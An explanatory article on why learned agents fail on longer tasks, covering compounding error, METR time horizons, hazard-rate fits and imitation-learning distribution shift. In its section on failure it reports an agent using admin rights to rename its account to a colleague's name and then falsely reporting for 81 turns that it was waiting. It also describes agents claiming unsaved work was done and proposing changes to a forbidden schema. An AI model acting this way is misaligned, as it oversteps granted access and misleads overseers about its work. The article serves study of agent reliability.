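# Why learned agents fail on tasks longer than those they were trained on

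## What counts as a longer task, and what counts as failing on one?

A learned agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sees the result, and that has learned, from data or by trial and error, how to choose. Examples include robots that fold laundry and language models that use tools to write software or do office work. Many learned agents succeed at every task length their developers trained and tested them on, but go wrong when a task has more steps or when many tasks follow one another. Researchers study this problem under several names, including "long-horizon" tasks, compounding error and length generalization. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers from 2024 to 2026 on language-model agents alone. It uses the term "horizon gap" to mean that even when models handle single steps well, the systems built on them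 cannot be relied on to finish long jobs.

People in this field use the same words for different things, so this section defines them using one example. Suppose a company has an agent keep a ledger of payments. For each invoice that arrives by email, the agent opens the attachment, reads the supplier and the amount, adds a line to the ledger and works out the new balance. It does this correctly ten times while someone watches. By the two-hundredth invoice the balance is wrong, and nobody knows when the error began.

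### The agent and its loop

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary, which comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. The environment is everything outside the agent that it interacts with, here the mailbox, the ledger file and the accounting software. In one step, the agent observes the current state and takes an action, such as opening an attachment or writing a line, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy is the learned rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment usually resets to a fresh starting state. If a tester restores an empty ledger and a clean mailbox after every ten invoices, each episode is ten invoices long. The company never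 empties its ledger, so its agent is in one very long episode.

Real agents rarely see the full state. The ledger agent sees the page it has open, plus whatever record it keeps of its earlier steps, and its policy has to work from those. There are therefore two things to reset, the environment and the agent's record, and it is easy to reset one and forget the other. (A fresh conversation on top of a half-wrong ledger is not a fresh start.)

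A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, the memory and the working loop. Chen and colleagues treat the scaffold as separate from the agent itself because the scaffold often limits how long a task the whole system can finish.

### Four senses of "longer"

A single task can be longer because it needs more dependent steps, which build on earlier ones. For example, processing an invoice in a foreign currency can require finding the exchange rate, converting the amount, and then calculating the tax on the converted amount. Length in this sense is the same whoever attempts the task. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measure it for their benchmark HORIZON as the smallest number of effective actions an optimal policy needs to finish. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones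 for under $200 takes eight, from the first search to the checkout.

They take the minimum because a bad agent can make any task look long. For example, it can spend fifty actions failing at one part of a short task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the horizon a task requires and the horizon a run realizes, and notes that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. So if longer logs contain more failures, the failures may have caused the extra length.

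Processing two hundred ordinary invoices is a series of short tasks rather than one long task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, makes this distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because many people, or many parallel calls to a model, could share the work. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

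METR's rule concerns the work, but the way a company runs its agent can make separate tasks depend on each other. If a fresh copy of the agent handles each invoice and a separate program keeps the balance, the two-hundredth invoice is no different from the first. If one copy handles them all without a reset, it reaches the two-hundredth with 199 invoices in its record and every mistake it has made so far in the ledger. HORIZON partly accounts for this. It lengthens tasks either by "depth", inserting necessary steps into one task, or by "breadth", joining separate tasks into one workflow. For breadth, it adds a term for the extra actions that joining brings, such as switching between goals and checking that earlier results still hold.

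The record can also grow, whatever happens to the task. *Organize then Retrieve* (2026), a paper on memory for language-model agents, explains that every observation and action is added to the history, while the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, stays fixed. According to the paper, text beyond the limit has to be dropped, and more and more of what remains is irrelevant to the next action. A long record and a long task need not go together. Chen and colleagues argue that the number of steps in a task, the amount a model can read at once and the persistence of a system's memory are independent properties. A scaffold that reduces each finished invoice to one line keeps the record short through a long job, though it may drop something that mattered. Answering one question about a thousand-page contract is a short task with a long record. In the ledger job, the steps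 and the record grow together, so a late failure does not by itself show which of them was responsible.

Task length can also be measured in human working time, the scale behind most headlines about how long a task AI can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and times them. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR says explicitly that this measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The people METR times are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" means two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and perhaps much less for someone who knows the files.

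Measuring tasks by the time they take people is convenient because it puts very different tasks on one scale, but it mixes the number of steps with the difficulty of each. A person might spend two hours tracing a missing payment, which may depend on a single insight, or two hours typing in invoices, which requires none. METR would not count the invoice work as a two-hour task.

The length of an actual run can also be measured in turns, tool calls, tokens (the words and word-pieces a language model reads and writes), elapsed hours, or changes to outside systems. Wang, Wen and colleagues contrast Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business whose runs exceed 20 million tokens of simple decisions, with RE-Bench, which sets time budgets of up to eight hours. Both test long tasks, but a good score on one does not necessarily predict much about performance on the other.

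### What training length means

Training length is the range of task lengths an agent encountered in training. The way to check whether the ledger agent's range includes two hundred invoices in a row depends on how the agent learned.

Some agents learn by imitating demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert (often a person steering the robot by remote control) doing the task. Each recording pairs the states the expert met with the actions the expert took. For these agents, training length is the length of the recordings, which are short for household robots. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulation framework for training such robots, reports that most episodes in its human demonstrations last 10 to 60 seconds, with a few beyond three minutes. The real-robot recordings in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) total 531.7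 hours over 32,518 runs, an average of just under a minute each, though some exceed 150 seconds.

The length of a recording can even disappear before learning starts. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trainers flatten all the demonstrations into one pool of M state-action pairs. As Santana sets it out, they then look for the policy parameters θ that minimise

(1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(aⱼ, f(sⱼ, θ)),

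where f(sⱼ, θ) is the policy's output in state sⱼ, aⱼ is what the expert did there, and ℓ measures the mismatch. Nothing in this average refers to how many steps came earlier. Length matters only through the situations that the pool happens to contain. A pool built from ten-invoice demonstrations has no ledger with 200 lines in it.

Agents that learn by trial and error practise in episodes, which usually have a time limit. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, put the typical gap between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. For a robot at work, they think it reasonable that a person might intervene every few hours or days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

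The number of steps does not settle what counts as a longer task either, because a time limit can mean two things. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. If the task really does end at the limit, a hopper that can observe the remaining time learns to fling itself forward in the last moments, and it would fall over if the simulation went on. If the limit is only there to give the agent varied practice, the learning algorithm should add an estimate of the reward still to come after the last state, rather than treat that state as the end of the task. A hopper trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps went on hopping for at least a million. Episode length alone does not show which of these two ways an agent was trained.

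A language-model agent has several training lengths, measured in units that are hard to convert into one another. The first is the maximum length of the text sequences the model learns to predict. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a paper on a Korean model, gives maximums of 4,000 tokens in the first stage of training, then 8,000, then 32,000. These figures concern reading, and a model can become used to long documents without ever having taken two hundred actions in a row.

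Models practice acting later in training, and developers measure the length of that practice differently. *ToolAnchor* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, caps each practice run at 100 turns. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks, counts turns, messages and tool calls separately, and warns against confusing the lengths of its reinforcement-learning runs with those of the example runs in its other training data. At four or five actions per invoice, two hundred invoices would take 800 to 1,000 actions. If each action takes a turn, that far exceeds a 100-turn cap, but a compact enough record of the work might still fit within 32,000 tokens.

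Outsiders mostly cannot look up how long the practice runs were for the best-known commercial models. Those lengths are details of training data and methods, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers disclose, found companies most opaque about training data, training compute, and what happens to their models after release. Competition is presumably a large part of the reason, since a developer that publishes how it built its practice runs helps rivals copy them.

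The secrecy makes failures harder to explain. If a commercial model goes wrong at invoice 187, its developer may never have trained it on runs longer than fifty invoices. Or it may have trained on runs of five hundred, and invoice 187 was a credit note with a confusing layout that it would have got wrong even at the start of a run. Training on longer runs might fix the first problem but do little for the second. An outsider can test the model on invoice 187 by itself, without the earlier history, but a pass shows only that the history mattered, not whether it was longer than anything in training. Firm claims about failure beyond training length therefore rest mainly on agents that researchers trained themselves or whose developers published the details.

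### What counts as failing

Suppose the ledger agent types 530 for invoice 40 when the amount is 350. The balance is now off by 180. On invoice 41 the agent reads the right amount and adds it correctly, but the balance is still off by 180.

Whether invoice 41 went well depends on the measure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines step accuracy as the share of updates from one step to the next that are correct, whether or not the state before the update was correct. Invoice 41 passes on this measure. Task accuracy is the share of whole tasks the agent completes correctly, and this task fails unless someone corrects the balance. The paper applies task accuracy strictly, so any mistake fails the task. A test that checks only the finished ledger is more lenient, since an agent that notices the 530 at invoice 60 and corrects it would pass. The strict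 version suits experiments in which every step has a known answer, while the lenient one is closer to how an employer would judge.

Sinha and colleagues also separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. The ledger agent has a written procedure, so it has almost nothing to plan, but it can still fail.

Task accuracy groups together failures that look quite different to the person who has to deal with them. The most obvious is a wrong result, where the agent finishes but the balance is off. The agent may also never finish, because it has stalled or fallen into a loop. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a web agent that clicks on something, gets no result, and keeps repeating the same click. They also describe a command that fails without an error message, after which the agent carries on as if it had worked. In the ledger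 job, an invoice would fail to save and the agent would then report that it was in the books. Such a silent failure is worse than a loop because nobody has a reason to check for it.

An agent can also break its instructions. In another of their examples, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments schema, the part of the database that holds payment tables, and a later cleanup step proposes deleting an index there. Checking the final result will not reliably catch such failures. The ledger may balance only because the agent unlocked a closed account. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish completion, which requires only the desired outcome at the end, from "policy-compliant" completion, which also requires that the agent was authorised to take every action along the way. ("Policy" here means the organisation's rules, not the learned rule that picks actions.) They classify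 separately a run in which the agent stops and hands the problem to a person, as the rules allow, which leaves the work unfinished but breaks nothing.

Older work on dependable computing distinguishes between a fault, an error and a failure. Suppose an agent keeping a company's accounts misreads invoice 40. The misreading is the fault, the wrong balance it leaves behind is the error, and the failure occurs when the company relies on that balance, possibly 160 invoices later. The question "Where did it go wrong?" can therefore have two correct answers, many invoices apart.

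One reported run had several of these problems at once. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, of which only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

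## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

Suppose the ledger agent enters 99 invoices out of 100 correctly, and nobody corrects its mistakes. Its chance of entering two in a row correctly is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. For ten in a row the chance is 90%, and for a hundred it is 37%. For two hundred it is only 13%, so the agent will usually make at least one mistake in a job of that length.

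This is the simplest account of why long tasks fail. It assumes that every step has the same chance p of being right, that a slip at one step makes a slip at the next neither more nor less likely, and that one wrong step ruins the task for good. The chance of getting through n steps is then

S(n) = pⁿ.

Setting S(n) equal to the success rate s that a user requires, and taking logarithms of both sides, gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate:

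n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer. (When p is near 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate.) An improvement from 99% to 99.9% is hard to notice on a test of single steps, but it raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 693. "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns", by Sinha and colleagues, takes its title from this effect, in which returns that seem to diminish on short tests can be large in terms of task length. The table also shows that requiring 99% success instead of 50% makes the feasible task 69 times shorter, however good the agent is.

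### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that autoregressive language models, the kind then in use, are doomed. These models write one token at a time and take each token they have written as input for the next. LeCun assumed that every token has some chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. He thought that only a major redesign could fix this.

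If each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that makes the whole answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

The weak assumption is that a wrong answer stays wrong. A model that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and rewrite the line. Even a modest ability to repair errors changes the result greatly. Suppose the ledger agent spoils a correct balance at 1% of steps, and whenever the balance is wrong, it has a 20% chance per step of noticing and repairing it. Over a long job, new errors and repairs become equally frequent, so 0.01 × (share of steps with a correct balance) = 0.20 × (share with a wrong one). The balance therefore has about a 95% chance of being correct at both step 200 and step 200,000. Without repairs, that chance would be 13%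 at step 200 and almost zero at step 2,000.

An agent can recover from an error only if it notices the error and can undo it. A payment to the wrong supplier, for example, may be impossible to reverse. For errors that can't be repaired, pⁿ still applies, but p is now the chance of completing a step without making such an error.

LeCun's conclusion also holds only if e stops falling at some point. For any fixed e, the model will fail on tasks beyond some length, but so will a human bookkeeper. The practical questions are what that length is and how quickly developers are extending it. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure both.

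### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR first measures how long each task takes by timing skilled people doing it. There are typically about four attempts per task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful ones, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half, so a single very slow attempt counts for less. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

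The agent then attempts each of the same tasks in six independent runs. A program scores the runs, and METR has several people review any that look like cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t).

P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β is how much the log-odds drop each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left-hand side is zero and log₂(t) = α/β. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so log₂(t) = (α − ln 4)/β at the 80% horizon, which is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon.

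METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to time people reliably on very short tasks. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If one task in a hundred is faulty, an agent has to succeed at all the others to reach 99%.

The original paper found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The leading horizon had been about an hour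 in March 2025, and three or four minutes in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, by METR's later estimate for that model. Growth has sped up, whereas it should have slowed if LeCun's e had a floor high enough to matter at these lengths.

The 27-hour figure applies to work that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

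The trend is much more certain than any single horizon estimate. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Such intervals are wide because long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours until it had longer tasks.

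*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. METR also excludes failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

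Equal jumps on METR's scale can represent different amounts of progress. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better, and it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range a task that takes people ten times longer is hardly any more difficult for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

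### Constant and falling hazard rates

A 50% horizon is only one point on the curve of success rate against task length. It isn't enough to predict how an agent with an even chance on an eight-hour task will do on a sixteen-hour one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple way to make that prediction, borrowed from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail.

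The central quantity there is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate might be constant per minute of human working time. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is pⁿ again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's together, since doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. It makes no difference whether one thinks of an hour's task as a single piece of work or as six pieces of ten minutes each.

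With a constant half-life, the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original METR paper, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. By eye, Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

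Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. The people METR timed succeeded on about 50% of tasks that were an hour and a half long. A constant hazard would reduce that to about 6% at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Ord called for a formal statistical comparison, and Gus Hamilton carried one out. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted Hamilton's result and gave up the constant hazard. Hamilton had used the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter, k:

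S(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1, rises with time when k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, with most near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord was persuaded because every model's estimate was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since adding a parameter to a curve never makes its best fit worse. Newer models had longer horizons, but their k was about the same as that of older models.

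The table below shows what these values imply. For comparison, it includes METR's log-logistic curve, with the slope set so that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | Success at half the 50% horizon | At twice the 50% horizon | At four times the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a fraction of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is five hours |
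|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 71% | 25% | 6% | 1/69 | 4 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 (AI agents) | 63% | 35% | 20% | 1/1,160 | 16 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 58% | 41% | 31% | 1/93,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 67% | 33% | 20% | 1/99 | 3 minutes |

With a falling hazard (k = 0.6), an agent succeeds on tasks four times its horizon about three times as often as it would under the constant hazard Ord first supposed. But it also fails more often on short tasks, so the tasks it can do with 99% reliability are far shorter.

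The Weibull curve for agents and the log-logistic curve are within four percentage points of each other between half and four times the horizon, where METR's data are densest. But the Weibull 99% horizon is only about a twelfth as long as the log-logistic one in this table, and a twentieth as long in the fits to METR's actual data. The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better overall. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that nobody knows which curve is right, so 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

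The row for people is a reason not to trust any of these curves for very short tasks. Taken literally, it means that a person with a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task has a 1% chance of failing a task that takes a fifth of a second. Nobody fitted the curve to tasks that short. The agent's 16 seconds is also an extrapolation, though a less extreme one.

The uncertainty matters most to people who plan to rely on agents unsupervised. Suppose the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape. The 99% horizon will then reach today's 50% horizon in about 22 months if the hazard is constant, or in about three years if k = 0.6. A company that needs 99% reliability on its own short tasks would do better to run several hundred of them and count the failures.

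### Why a falling hazard need not mean that runs get safer

METR's data cannot directly show that an agent an hour into a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just begun, though Ord's title suggests this by saying that hazard rates decline "as a Task Goes On". Each data point gives the human time for a whole task and whether the agent succeeded, and the fits use no record of when in a run the agent went wrong. The hazard rate comes from comparing success on longer tasks with success on different, shorter tasks.

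A pooled hazard (the failure rate among all runs still going) can fall even when no run becomes safer. Suppose a company starts 1,000 runs of its ledger agent. Half the runs get clean typed invoices, which the agent misreads 1% of the time, and half get blurry scans, which it misreads 20% of the time. Both rates stay fixed, and a run ends at its first mistake.

| Invoices done | Typed runs still correct | Scanned runs still correct | Share of surviving runs that fail at the next invoice |
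|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 452 | 54 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 409 | 6 | 1.3% |
| 40 | 334 | 0 | 1.0% |

The agent appears to improve during a run in the last column because runs with blurry scans fail early and drop out of the count, leaving the typed ones. A run that has lasted 40 invoices is less likely to fail at the next one than a run picked at random at the start, but only because its invoices are almost certainly typed. If the company sends that run a blurry scan, the risk of failing on it is 20% again.

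Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the hazard could be constant within every task and still not look constant when the tasks are combined. The same could be true of people, since METR's human curve pools workers of different ability, and the weaker ones fail sooner. So the lower k for people may reflect a more varied group, better recovery from mistakes, or both.

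There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. It solved about a third of them on every run, failed about a third on every run, and solved the rest on some runs but not others. If the agent had had a 50% chance of solving each task on each run, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time, rather than two-thirds of the time.

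Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If success depended only on human time and repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. The flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes probably accounts for some of the fall in the hazard that Hamilton measured, though nobody has worked out how much. If 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute ones, success barely drops over that range, and the implied hazard is close to zero because of which tasks are in the suite.

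So a 50% success rate at some length mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it cannot. After a failure, running the agent again may well work on a task with mixed results, but it won't work on a task from the third that the agent always fails.

The curve alone may not show which case applies. Suppose one agent makes mistakes at random on 1% of invoices, while another errs only by always misreading one supplier's layout, which appears in 1% of invoices. On a random pile of n invoices, each agent has a 0.99ⁿ probability of making no mistakes. Processing the pile a second time would catch most of the first agent's mistakes but none of the second's.

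### Holding the steps alike

A cleaner test of pⁿ keeps the kind of step fixed and varies only the number of steps. Mittal (2026) did this in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, using nine language models and four artificial tasks in 10,664 runs, with a program that supplied the correct answer to each. In one task, the model updated several account balances through a series of operations, much like the ledger agent. In another, it tracked the value of a single variable through a series of assignments with distractions in between. In the third, it applied a series of edits to a short piece of text. In the last, it followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next one, so it could not plan the route in advance.

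For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three shapes for the fall in success: a geometric curve (pⁿ), a straight line, and a threshold where success holds steady and then drops. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of them. For every model, success fell faster on text editing than on the account balances or the single variable, which makes sense because one wrong edit spoils everything after it. The most severe collapse in the study was on the hidden chain.

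This is decent support for pⁿ as a first approximation, but the three shapes did not include a Weibull curve or a mixture of easy and hard cases, so the result does not show that the hazard was constant. Mittal reports that step accuracy actually fell during long runs. The models, which include Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the lengths at which they broke down are weak evidence about the best current models.

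Some of the results on the hidden chain do not follow pⁿ. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, but at sixteen links none succeeded more than a third of the time. Qwen2.5-72B had a perfect score at two and four links, and scored 87% at eight. Under pⁿ, doubling the length squares the success rate, so it should have scored about 76% at sixteen, but it scored 13%. All the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about fifteen attempts at each length, but even with so few attempts, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

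Mittal also projects success onto longer tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, and gets 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100. Those figures cannot come from raising 0.61 to a power, because 0.61⁸ is about 0.02. Mittal does not give the calculation, but averaging over cases with very different reliabilities would produce similar numbers. For example, if one combination of model and task has a reliability of 0.98 and another has 0.24, their average is 0.61. At 8 steps the first succeeds 85% of the time and the second almost never, which averages to 43%. If the projection works this way, the 42% averages agents that mostly succeed with agents that almost always fail, and is a poor forecast for either.

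## Why can one small error lead an agent into situations it was never trained on?

The formula pⁿ treats mistakes as independent. This is roughly right for the ledger agent, because misreading one invoice doesn't make the next one harder to read. In many other tasks, the agent's actions determine what it sees next, so a mistake can make the following steps harder.

Suppose a developer trains a car to steer by imitation. A good driver drives for several hours while a camera records the road and a sensor records the steering wheel's angle, and the car learns to predict the angle from the picture. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly every picture shows the road from there. On its first drive alone, the car steers slightly too far right and ends up thirty centimetres off centre. The kerb is now closer, and the lane markings cross the picture at an unusual angle. No recording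 shows what the driver would do from this position, so the car's next steering angle is a guess. If the guess is poor, the car drifts further and the view becomes even less like the recordings.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. It often comes from a change in the environment, as when a car trained in summer has to drive in snow. Here the road and the weather are the same as in training, and the car's own driving caused the shift.

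Ordinary testing tends to miss this because developers usually check the predicted angles against recordings held back from training, and those pictures also come from the middle of the lane. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy will meet.

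### How the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the learner's error rate, meaning the share of steps at which it would choose a different action from the expert's in the situations the expert meets.

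1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states. Its chance of making the first mistake at any given step is therefore no higher than its error rate on the expert's states at that step.
2. Those error rates average ε, so over T steps they add up to εT. The chance of leaving the expert's path at all is at most εT.
3. After leaving the path, the learner is in situations that its training did not cover. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them.
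4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT².

With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step and runs of T = 100 steps, the learner makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per run on the expert's states. When it acts on its own, up to 10% of its runs leave the expert's path, and each of those can lose up to 100 steps. The expected loss is therefore up to 10 steps per run, which is 100 times the figure from the test on held-back recordings.

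The car averages 10 of its 100 steps off course only if all the errors fall on the first step. A learner that gets the first step wrong 10% of the time and every later step right still has an average error rate of 0.001. If the error rate is the same at every step and the car never recovers, it averages 4.9 steps off course, because most of the cars that go wrong do so partway through. In both cases, the average grows roughly with the square of the length for short drives, so doubling the length of a short drive roughly quadruples the number of steps the car can expect to spend off course.

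### DAgger and the value of recovery

The missing recordings are those that show what the expert does after the learner has gone wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect them, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
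2. Let that policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and repeat from step 2.

In the driving example, the car drives itself while the expert notes the correct steering angle for each view, including the views from beside the kerb. The paper tested the method on a kart-racing game with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

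How much this helps depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learner steers for the first t steps of a drive and the expert steers for the rest. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the learner errs at that step, and the error then adds at most u to the cost. If the learner errs at a share ε of the steps in its own runs, moving the handover from the start of a T-step drive to the end adds at most uεT.

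On an empty road, where the expert can bring the car back to the centre within five steps, u is about 5. Beside a cliff, one wrong turn can ruin the whole drive, so u can be as large as T, and the limit goes back to εT². The table compares the limits for ε = 0.001.

| Steps (T) | Mistakes on the expert's states (εT) | Limit for plain imitation (εT²) | Limit with DAgger if u = 5 (uεT) |
|---|---|---|---|
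| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |

The table makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. In the last column, ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, which are more varied than the expert's, so choosing the right action in them is harder. Ross and colleagues' guarantee also includes a constant that the table omits, and it requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, each of which takes up the expert's time.

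### When length carries no penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation (behavioural cloning) can avoid the T². They start from the fact that ε measures how often the learner makes mistakes, but not how those mistakes are spread over runs. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a thousand runs contain 100 mistakes. If all 100 fall in a single run, which the learner gets wrong from start to finish, only 0.1% of runs leave the expert's path, and the expected cost is at most 0.1. If they fall in 100 different runs, 10% of runs leave the path, and the expected cost can reach 10.

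The chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run is therefore what matters. Researchers can measure this chance on the expert's runs, because the learner's run and the expert's are identical until the first disagreement.

Training can reduce this chance directly if it minimises the logarithmic loss,

−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

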